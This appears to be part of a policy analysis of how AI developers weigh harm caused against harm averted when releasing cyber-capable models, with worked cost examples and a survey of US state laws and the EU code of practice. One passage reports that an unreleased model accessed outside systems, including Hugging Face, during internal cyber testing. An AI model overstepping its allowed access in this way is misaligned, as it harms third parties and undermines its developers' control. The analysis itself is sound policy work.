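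| Choice | Implied harm weight | Other rules that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Below 0.43 | Subtraction that also counts large benefits outside security |
| Defenders-first release | 0.43 to 2.48 | Worst case over a range of probabilities; a 0.1% limit on the chance of losing over $500 billion; a $10 billion cap on harm caused |
| Withholding | Above 2.48 | Minimax; minimax regret; average of the worst 5%; a 0.1% limit on the chance of losing over $250 billion |

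If a company cared only about security and chose public release on these figures, it would be treating a dollar of harm it caused as less important than 43 cents of harm it averted. Jaya Baloo, the security executive who opposes restrictions on cyber-capable models, told Help Net Security that policymakers should ask whether the total defensive benefit outweighs the advantage to attackers. Her test counts harm caused and harm averted equally. Both forms of release pass it in the example, so it can show that the model should be released but not who should get it first.

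An outsider also needs to know the developer's estimates to infer its weight, and companies seldom publish them. Suppose a developer withholds the model. If it accepts the 1% probability of disaster, its weight must be above 2.48. If it believes the probability is 3% and uses the increase from "attackers lead", any weight above about 1.5 is enough to justify withholding. At 6%, it would withhold the model even with a weight of one. An outsider could easily mistake a pessimistic forecast for an unusual aversion to causing harm.

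Benefits outside security have the opposite effect. If they made public release worth $30 billion a year more than defenders-first release, a developer using any weight up to about 1.9 could choose public release.

It is harder to tell which rule a developer is following when different rules lead to the same decision. A developer with a weight of three and a developer that refuses any real chance of a $250 billion loss would both withhold the model. They would decide differently only if the benefit to defenders grew a great deal while the chance of disaster stayed the same. The first developer would then release the model, and the second would still withhold it. Real models don't allow this comparison, because a better model usually changes the help to both sides and the chance of disaster together.

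A developer may also have had reasons for its decision that have little to do with harm. It might restrict a model because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, or release one because a rival is taking its customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that both companies were approaching stock market listings. They had to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. Either aim could influence a release, so an outsider who treated the whole decision as a judgment about harm would misjudge how much weight the developer gave to harm.

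### Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was the clearest case of a developer holding back a model because of what it could do. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

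The figure of six completions in ten that Anterola and colleagues used comes from a later version of the same model. AISI reported that result in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The later version also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. A developer that bases a release decision on tests of one version can therefore underestimate the capabilities of the version its users eventually get.

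Neither simulated network had anyone defending it, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and restricted it to the partners in Project Glasswing. In Fortune that day, Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's concern that the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely in 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, summarised the company's argument as a need to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic expected another company to release a model with similar abilities in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

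These are reasons for choosing an order of access, and they fit subtraction with a harm weight between 0.43 and 2.48. They also match *The Oracle's Gambit*, in which defenders gain from being one model ahead. They fit minimax less well. A company that cared only about the worst outcome would have had little reason to give the model to about fifty organisations, any of which could leak it, unless it thought rivals would soon make withholding it dangerous too.

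Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the participants and gave $4 million to organisations that secure open-source software. It could have kept the model from attackers without spending this money, so the spending suggests that it also valued the model's ability to prevent harm. The spending is better evidence of this than Anthropic's announcement, although free credits also attract future customers.

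No written threshold obliged Anthropic to restrict the model. Anterola and colleagues point out that the company's February policy had dropped cyberattacks as a category, after an earlier version left the exact threshold undecided. Anthropic kept testing for cyberattack ability but hadn't committed to respond to a particular result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model crossed an internal limit or whether executives made a new judgment about its help to attackers and defenders.

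Another possible explanation for the limited release is the cost of running the model. Project Glasswing participants paid $25 for each million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. By November, Anthropic was charging $8 and $40 for the model's successors. If the earlier price reflected running costs, Anthropic might have struggled to offer the model to everyone in April, whatever it thought about attackers. But the company may instead have based the price on what large firms would pay.

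### Counting repairs to Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws before any public release, according to *The Oracle's Gambit*. Supporters of giving defenders access first can reasonably cite this as a success, but a count of flaws does not measure how much harm was averted.

Suppose attackers would have found and used 1% of the 271 flaws, and each would have caused $10 million of damage. The repairs then averted about $27 million of harm. If attackers would have used 10%, and each would have caused $100 million of damage, the repairs averted about $2.7 billion. The count of 271 is consistent with both estimates, and nobody has data that would rule out either.

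Mozilla's 271 repairs left other flaws in Firefox, as Ament and colleagues later showed by attacking it with GLM-5.3. The repairs may still have helped, since attackers might have found even more openings without them. Measuring their value would require estimating how much harder each one made the next attack. A browser with thousands of remaining flaws might gain less from 271 repairs than one with only a few hundred.

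### GPT-5.5 and trusted access

OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. The public version of GPT-5.5 had strict safeguards, and OpenAI gave versions with fewer safeguards only to vetted defenders.

In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level in its framework. Its models' scores on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. The company also acknowledged that no system could be guaranteed to prevent all misuse without severely impairing defensive work. It accepted some misuse to keep the defensive uses, which is compensatory reasoning. Under an absolute limit on help to attackers, it would have had to accept the damage to defenders instead.

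The vetted route, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a small partner programme. OpenAI then extended it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. These users could get a version of an earlier model that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that defenders should have broad access, but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Later in April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) presented a plan for "democratizing" AI-powered defence.

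GPT-5.5 may have been less dangerous than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to about fifty chosen organisations, so the companies' different release decisions don't necessarily show that OpenAI put less weight on harm. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated corporate attack in three of ten attempts. The earlier version of Mythos Preview also completed it three times and the later version six times, but with only ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference. Epoch AI combined many tests and found a clearer gap. It put the version of Mythos Preview that Project Glasswing participants received about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

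The two companies may also have had different options. OpenAI could offer the public a version with safeguards it trusted, while Anthropic would not broaden access to its model until it had built such safeguards. To see how much this matters, suppose the developer in the invented example can add safeguards that reduce the expected harm from public release to $12 billion and the expected harm it averts to $28 billion.

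| Option | Harm caused, $ billion | Harm averted, $ billion | Harm weights for which it is best |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Public release without safeguards | 29.6 | 31.8 | Below 0.22 |
| Public release with safeguards | 12 | 28 | 0.22 to 1.84 |
| Defenders-first release | 9.3 | 23.04 | 1.84 to 2.48 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | Above 2.48 |

A developer with a weight of one would choose defenders-first release if it had no such safeguards, but would choose a safeguarded public release if it had them. So Anthropic and OpenAI could have made different choices in April with the same weight. Having the safeguards also narrows the range of weights that a defenders-first release implies, from 0.43–2.48 to 1.84–2.48. An outsider therefore has to know which options a developer rejected, including any it never announced, to infer its weight from its decision.

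### Safeguards and wider access

Anthropic's later decisions fit this account. In June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards on cybersecurity requests. It had good reason to add them because a Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), took 31 minutes in one test to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

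A developer could move from restricted to public access because it gives harm a constant weight against benefit, or because it caps the harm it will accept. Safeguards reduce the harm a release causes, so a developer with a cap would wait until the harm fell below it. In April, Anthropic's stated condition was sufficient safeguards. It did not offer to release the model sooner if defenders benefited more than expected, which suggests a cap slightly more than a weighing of both sides.

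In August Anthropic widened access in another way, by letting business customers scan their code with Claude Mythos 5 without giving them the model itself. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it argued that users have much less opportunity to steer a model towards harmful work when they receive only a patch or a security alert than when they can talk to the model directly. Customers get a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, and a person must approve each patch. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for people securing open-source software.

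This arrangement could satisfy developers that weigh harm caused against harm averted very differently. If patches and alerts averted $10 billion of harm and caused $1 billion, even a developer that gave harm caused nine times as much weight as harm averted would offer them. Some risk would remain, because attackers can also use a list of flaws. Anthropic restricts scans to code that the customer owns, but a dishonest customer might try to upload a copy of somebody else's program. The low estimate of harm would hold only if Anthropic detected such uploads.

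In November, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms, as it had in June. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is available to all users, with safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 cost the same, so a shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for restricting Mythos. A security researcher who fails the vetting can buy just as much of Fable and put the same load on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic also gives up some sales to people who want the unfiltered version. Concern about misuse is a more convincing explanation in November than it was in April, when the restricted model also had a high price.

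Anthropic did not make every decision about access alone. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, mentions that Anthropic had pulled earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. Those withdrawals therefore reflect the government's view rather than how heavily Anthropic weighs harm.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

In August, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the Hugging Face incident "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities"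 of the company's models.

The incident affects the inferred weights because a model that only employees can use may still harm outsiders during testing. A developer that knows this would see less advantage in withholding, so its decision to release could reflect a higher harm weight than the table suggests. If withholding caused $3 billion of expected harm, defenders-first release would be better than withholding for any weight below 23.04 ÷ 6.3, or about 3.7, instead of 2.48.

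OpenAI responded by pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and error. It also expanded its monitoring, which it expected to add about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These measures show how much computing power and time OpenAI was willing to give up for safety, but not how heavily it weighs harm, because the resources were mostly its own. A company might spend heavily on monitoring yet refuse to delay a patch for a hospital.

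On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical cyber threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly, with the strongest cyber abilities limited to trusted testers at first. This plan fits either a cap on the harm left after safeguards or a direct weighing of benefits against harm. A rule that rejected any model with those abilities would have blocked the release regardless of its benefits.

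OpenAI has argued that there is a "defender's window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread. *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an OpenAI open letter that Anthropic also supported in late August, predicted that this would happen within months. OpenAI has made the same argument for a programme aimed at the people who protect water, electricity and local government systems, many of whom have small staffs and old equipment.

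Early access is more valuable to defenders if attackers will soon have similar models, but that doesn't determine how many defenders should get it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for starting with about fifty organisations, since broad access could give attackers the model and end the defenders' head start. OpenAI used the argument to support access for thousands. Both positions are coherent, and which is better depends mainly on how often vetted users leak or misuse a model. A company that sells security tools also gains customers by persuading people that time is short, though its warning may still be true.

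### Withholding a method of attack

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The question was now who could know about a model's findings rather than who could use the model. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They also tightened security around their strongest models and began adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop similar attacks.

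In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that Mythos Preview helped find, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers without giving criminals anything to break into. The December weaknesses, by contrast, were in cryptography that people already rely on.

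In the December case, organisations can protect themselves without knowing the attack by moving to the American post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Repairing an ordinary software flaw, by contrast, usually requires knowing what the flaw is. Publishing the new methods would therefore have helped attackers a lot and defenders comparatively little. If publication would have caused $20 billion of harm and averted $1 billion by persuading slow organisations to move sooner, a developer would withhold the methods if it gave harm caused more than 0.05 times the weight of harm averted.

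Nearly every rule, including subtraction, minimax and a cap on harm, favours secrecy in such a case. The statement is therefore poor evidence of which rule the companies follow, even though it is the most dramatic act of withholding in 2026. The companies also consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, so the decision was only partly theirs.

Secrecy prevents outside cryptographers from checking the findings, and it may leave an organisation with hundreds of old systems unsure which to replace first. The companies defended their research by arguing that trust in cryptography comes from its surviving repeated attempts to break it. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy will become less valuable over time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to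 finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and organisations that move more slowly will be exposed for longer if somebody else finds the same weaknesses.

### What happened in the autumn

The observable results are mixed. Security researchers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws in October that some called the month "Black October". Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

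A wave of disclosures may mean that defenders are finally finding flaws that had been in software for years, which people can now repair. But attackers can also use the disclosures before users install the patches. The number of attacks measures harm better than the number of flaws does, but it leaves out how much damage each attack did and what caused it.

The October disclosures were awkward for Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open-weight models. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable and which had been downloadable for more than a month with little public sign of harm. He thought a leak would have sped up existing trends without suddenly raising the risk.

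By the end of October, Lambert still largely held that view but was nervous about it (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). He now expected companies to be forced into an expensive change in how they maintain software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He distinguished this from public infrastructure going down, which had not happened. He also noted that cryptocurrency firms have a long history of thefts, so the Binance incident is weak evidence of a new kind of harm. Reports that emergency response teams were strained looked to him like "the system working".

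The timing weakens Lambert's comparison. Defenders had access to Mythos Preview for about five months before people could download GLM-5.3. By then, Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws, and other organisations had been repairing theirs. If GLM-5.3's first weeks were quiet, that head start may be part of the reason. Attackers with the same abilities in April would have faced software that defenders had not yet used those abilities to repair.

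The opposite conclusion is just as hard to prove, because both sides' explanations predict a quiet spring and a worse autumn. Supporters of broad access could argue that attacks rose in the autumn because too few defenders had good tools in the spring. Supporters of restriction could reply that attacks rose only after attackers obtained strong open-weight models, and that an earlier release would have brought the rise forward to April.

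To choose between them, someone would need to know what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone or to nobody. Neither happened in April, and the companies' choices overlapped, since GPT-5.5 was already public with safeguards while Anthropic was restricting its own model. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and attackers who learned from one may have switched to another. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access is the closest to a controlled test, but it measures how firms found and repaired flaws, not how many more attacks a public release would have caused.

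Evidence about ordinary attacks is also of little use for estimating the risk of disaster, which accounts for much of the disagreement between the rules. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of disaster from unrestricted access to such a model is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. After a full year of unrestricted access without a disaster, the probability that the 1% figure is right rises only from 50% to about 52%. GLM-5.3 has been available for a few months, so even a calm autumn would have been very weak evidence about whether the cautious companies were right to fear a disaster.

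## What laws and regulators ask developers to weigh

In 2026, developers made most of their release decisions under frameworks they wrote themselves. Lawmakers can require a developer to publish a framework and follow it, which leaves the developer free to choose how to weigh help to attackers against help to defenders. They can also prohibit releases above a certain level of risk, which removes at least part of that choice. American states have settled on requiring publication, after lawmakers in California and New York tried and failed to add a prohibition. The European Union's code of practice includes a prohibition but lets each developer propose the limit.

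Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set limits on risk. Whoever sets a limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how to deal with uncertainty about both, and how much safety measures may cost. The table compares three state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315), the EU code, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. None of the five tells developers how to weigh harms against benefits.

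| Rules | Harm that counts | Credit for help to defenders | Who does the weighing | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | No provision | The developer | The developer must do what its own framework promises |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | No provision | The developer, though the European Commission can intervene | The developer may not proceed |
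| White House accord | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, with no amount given | None reported | The developer, its auditors and a board committee | The developer fixes the problems they find |

### Duties to follow one's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. The text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each company to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company defines thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, and reviews those safeguards before releasing a model. A State Assembly committee, analysing an earlier draft, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these frameworks.

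Companies with opposite rules can therefore all comply. In the invented example, one developer could publish a framework based on minimax and withhold the model, while another could publish one based on subtraction and release the same model to defenders first.

The duty also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. If a company promises never to accept more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and breaks that promise, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But a framework that lets the chief executive accept any remaining risk is almost impossible to break. A developer may also change a threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

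SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements may do more to expose the rule a company actually follows. Suppose a company published a strict cap on help to attackers but privately let a model exceed it because the model was so good at repairing software. Its public account of how it manages catastrophic risk would be misleading. The law lets a company give a model credit for helping defenders, but a company that does so secretly risks violating the ban.

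California's law mentions balancing only in the legislature's findings, which state that government interventions should balance the technology's benefits against its material risks. That finding describes how to make policy and gives developers no instruction. New York copied many of California's findings but left that one out.

SB 53 also requires companies to describe how they use national and international standards, which differ on whether risk includes benefits. Ziosi and colleagues explain that ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk only in terms of harm. A company that built its framework on ISO 31000 would find it easier to argue that help to defenders belongs in the assessment.

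New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it requires the same frameworks as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk the same way. Under the bill that gave the act its present form (New York State Assembly, 2026), a first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the act. A new state office may ask for more reporting, but the bill doesn't explicitly give it power to set a limit on risk.

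From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly audit by a third party that has no financial interest in the developer and whose pay does not depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits, though California has considered them twice. A State Assembly committee proposed amendments to an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have started audits in 2028. A previous version of SB 53 would have started them in 2030, but legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

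Without audits, enforcement in California depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The Illinois auditor will have much better information but will use it to judge whether a company complies, not whether the risk is worth taking, so a company with a reckless framework could pass every year by following it.

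### What the states count as a catastrophe

The three state laws share a definition of catastrophic risk that treats weapons and cyberattacks differently. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it covers a model that gives people expert-level assistance. For cyberattacks, it covers a model that acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This clause probably covers a model that does $2 billion of damage after a single instruction. If a criminal directs the model through every stage of an equally damaging attack, the developer can argue that a human was supervising it and that the clause doesn't apply.

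Much of the offensive uplift described in earlier sections is help to human attackers, which the definition may not cover. This gap is shrinking as models learn to carry out whole attacks alone, but the definition still excludes a model that makes thousands of human criminals slightly more effective.

The definition also contains a baseline. It excludes risk from information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a search engine, but not a rival's AI model. This prevents the baseline from rising with each model release, because a company can't excuse its own model by citing the last one. However, the definition may also count some information as dangerous even after everyone can get it from an open-weight model.

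The definition's $1 billion figure sets a threshold for severity but not for probability. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the laws do not specify whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is material.

The laws' $1 billion trigger counts damage from a single incident, so it can't be compared directly with estimates of expected yearly harm, such as the $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues calculated for public access to a model like Mythos Preview. If a model led to ten million extra frauds of $5,000 each in a year, the yearly harm would be $50 billion, but no single fraud would come near the trigger. A model with a 0.1% chance each year of enabling one $2 billion attack would have an expected yearly harm of only $2 million from that attack, yet it could count as a catastrophic risk.

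Anterola and colleagues also note that their baseline for the cost of cybercrime includes spending on security, whereas the state laws count damage to or loss of property. New York excludes losses in share value, so a $5 billion fall in a company's stock price after a break-in would not count.

The laws don't define an incident either. A worm that damages 100,000 firms in one night looks like one incident. But if 100,000 criminals each use the same model to rob a different firm, a court might count 100,000 incidents, even if the total losses are the same.

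### The weighing inside "unreasonable risk"

The failed prohibitions in California and New York both used a standard of unreasonable risk. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Unlike SB 53, the bill explicitly covered a series of attacks. It also covered models that gave people precise instructions as well as models that attacked by themselves.

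The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar ban. It applied to an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

This sounds like a fixed limit on danger, but American courts usually treat it as a comparison. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, describes a risk as unreasonable when it outweighs the usefulness of the act that creates it. Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. A person owes a precaution if

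cost of the precaution < probability of the loss × size of the loss

Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance each year of contributing to a $1 billion loss, and a safeguard that costs $3 million a year would remove that chance. The expected loss is $5 million a year, which is more than the safeguard costs, so the developer has a duty to use it, and releasing the model without it creates an unreasonable risk.

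But the same safeguard might also stop security engineers from using the model to prevent $4 million of harm. If a court adds that amount to the cost of the precaution, the total is $7 million, and the developer no longer has a duty to add the safeguard. Help to defenders therefore counts as part of the precaution's cost, although it isn't explicit in the phrase "unreasonable risk".

If everything in the invented example is counted, the formula gives the same answer as subtraction. The developer must choose defenders-first release over public release but need not withhold the model. If a court counted only the developer's own lost profit, and that came to $3 billion, the developer would have to withhold the model, because withholding it would prevent $9.3 billion of expected harm.

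SB 1047 left courts to decide whether a model's benefits counted in judging if its developer had taken reasonable care. The bill listed relevant considerations, such as the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. The list did not mention the model's benefits, but it did not rule them out.

A jury applying the standard would also get a one-sided picture, because it would hear from the hospital that lost its records but probably not from the companies that avoided an attack. Judges rarely give juries the formula and instead ask them what a reasonable person would have done, so nobody could tell afterwards how much weight the jurors gave to benefits. Applying the formula to deaths would also require putting a value on a life, as subtracting harms from benefits would. The formula is more lenient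 than the British industrial standard, which requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk.

Still, unlike the present laws, the standard would have allowed a court to find a developer's decision unlawful even if the decision followed the developer's framework exactly.

Neither ban became enforceable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 put those recommendations into law, and AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called it the "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill.

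New York's governor signed the ban, but it was removed before the act took effect. According to A&O Shearman, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly signed the legislature's text on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to change it the following January. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how they replaced much of it with California's wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the result "narrower and less punitive". For example, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

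Both states' laws retain a trace of the old standard in their findings, under which developers should take "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings explain a law's purpose and don't create a duty. But New York's act leaves developers' other legal duties in place, including those under ordinary negligence law, where the test is still unreasonable risk. A victim can sue for negligence only after suffering harm and must show that the developer's model contributed to it, so few such cases are likely to succeed.

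### Acceptable risk in the European Union

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to requiring companies to keep risk below a threshold. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which defines systemic risk in terms of large-scale negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The code's fourth commitment requires signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk, explain why the criteria are adequate, and apply them with a safety margin. Signatories may proceed with developing or releasing a model only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they have to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model.

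The developer still chooses the criteria, which are normally levels of ability, including at least one the model has not yet reached. In the invented example, a developer that capped expected harm at $10 billion would have to reject public release, while one that capped it at $30 billion could accept it. Each would have to justify its cap to the European Commission's AI Office, which is more than American law requires.

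The commitment does not mention benefits, but defence can still affect the result because the code lists the balance between offence and defence among the sources of risk a developer should consider. A company could therefore argue that an attack is less likely to succeed because defenders will have the same model. This would lower the estimate of harm from attacks, but the company could not also count unrelated crime the model prevents, as it could if benefits were subtracted from harms.

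Benefits can also influence how much risk a company decides to accept. If a company set a lenient limit because its models help hospitals, it would be letting benefits offset risks once, when it set the limit. It would then apply the limit as a cap, without weighing benefits again in each decision.

The Commission has stronger powers than the American states. It can order a company to restrict or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies don't have to sign the code, and Meta refused to, but the AI Act itself still requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks.

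European and Californian rules can also reinforce each other. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model above acceptable risk, which is the kind of promise the EU code asks for. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its published framework, so California's attorney general could in principle enforce that promise too. OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable through what it calls a "holistic judgment", so a breach would be hard to prove unless the company's own records showed that it had judged the risk too high.

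### Two fields that weigh benefits openly

American officials have had to explicitly weigh benefits against risks when deciding whether to fund research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Under a 2017 Department of Health and Human Services framework, reviewers had to find that the potential benefits to society justified the risks and that no feasible, equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk. A 2024 government-wide policy widened the oversight and kept the comparison of risks and benefits.

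The test for alternatives is stricter in one respect than subtracting harms from benefits, because a project with a large net benefit still fails if a safer method would work as well. But it might rule out very few AI releases. In the invented example, defenders-first release averts 28% less harm than public release, so a reviewer who read the test literally would not count it as an alternative. The reviewer would then have to judge whether the extra risk of public release was justified.

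In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to pause federal funding for what his order called dangerous gain-of-function research, and told the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. The pause replaced weighing with a prohibition for the research it covers, so a project can't continue however large its expected benefit. It also shows that a government can quickly abandon a rule that allows benefits to offset risks once it stops trusting the people who estimate the benefits.

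Reviewers of this research assume that both benefits and harms spread widely. Better understanding of a disease could help patients anywhere, and an accident could hurt people anywhere, including in countries that had no say in the decision. The scientists and their institution benefit earlier and more certainly than anyone else, much as a developer does when it releases a model whose benefits and harms also spread widely.

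Medicines approval, by contrast, assumes that the person who bears the risk is also the person who may benefit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers how serious the condition is, what treatments already exist, and how strong the evidence is for a drug's benefits and risks. It could well approve a drug that cured 900 of every 1,000 patients with a fatal disease and killed five, because every patient faces the same odds and can refuse the drug. But if an AI model protected 900 companies and ruined five others, those five might never have used the model or agreed to its release.

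Opioid painkillers are a closer comparison, because drugs prescribed to one person can kill others, such as the patient's relatives or people who buy diverted pills. The FDA considers these drugs' wider effects on public health as well as their effects on patients. It can also limit who may prescribe or dispense a drug if the benefits would not otherwise outweigh the risks. This resembles giving a model to vetted defenders, except that a public agency sets the limits and states that it is weighing benefits against risks.

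Drug companies must also run trials and provide substantial evidence that a drug works before they can sell it. Regulators would reject a harmless pill that had no effect, so medicines approval requires a minimum benefit, while AI thresholds do not. A developer that wanted credit for helping defenders could run a similar trial by giving the model to some security teams and not others, then counting successful attacks on each group. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access to Mythos Preview is a rough version of such a trial, but early access was not assigned at random.

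Critics of the FDA have long argued that it gets more blame for approving a drug that kills people than for delaying one that would have saved lives, since few people ever learn who would have been saved. A regulator of AI releases would face the same imbalance, and might end up using a harm weight well above one even if its legal mandate required it to weigh harms and benefits equally.

A regulator can at least choose whose losses to weigh more heavily. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A rule for AI could similarly give extra weight to losses at hospitals and small utilities. Neither the state laws nor the EU's commitment on acceptable risk requires this.

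### Federal review and the power to stop training

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency weighed the risks and benefits that open-weight models add beyond those of closed models and existing technology. It concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

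The agency prepared that report under an executive order that President Biden issued and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. Researchers have since gathered some of the evidence the agency wanted, including measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyberattack ability.

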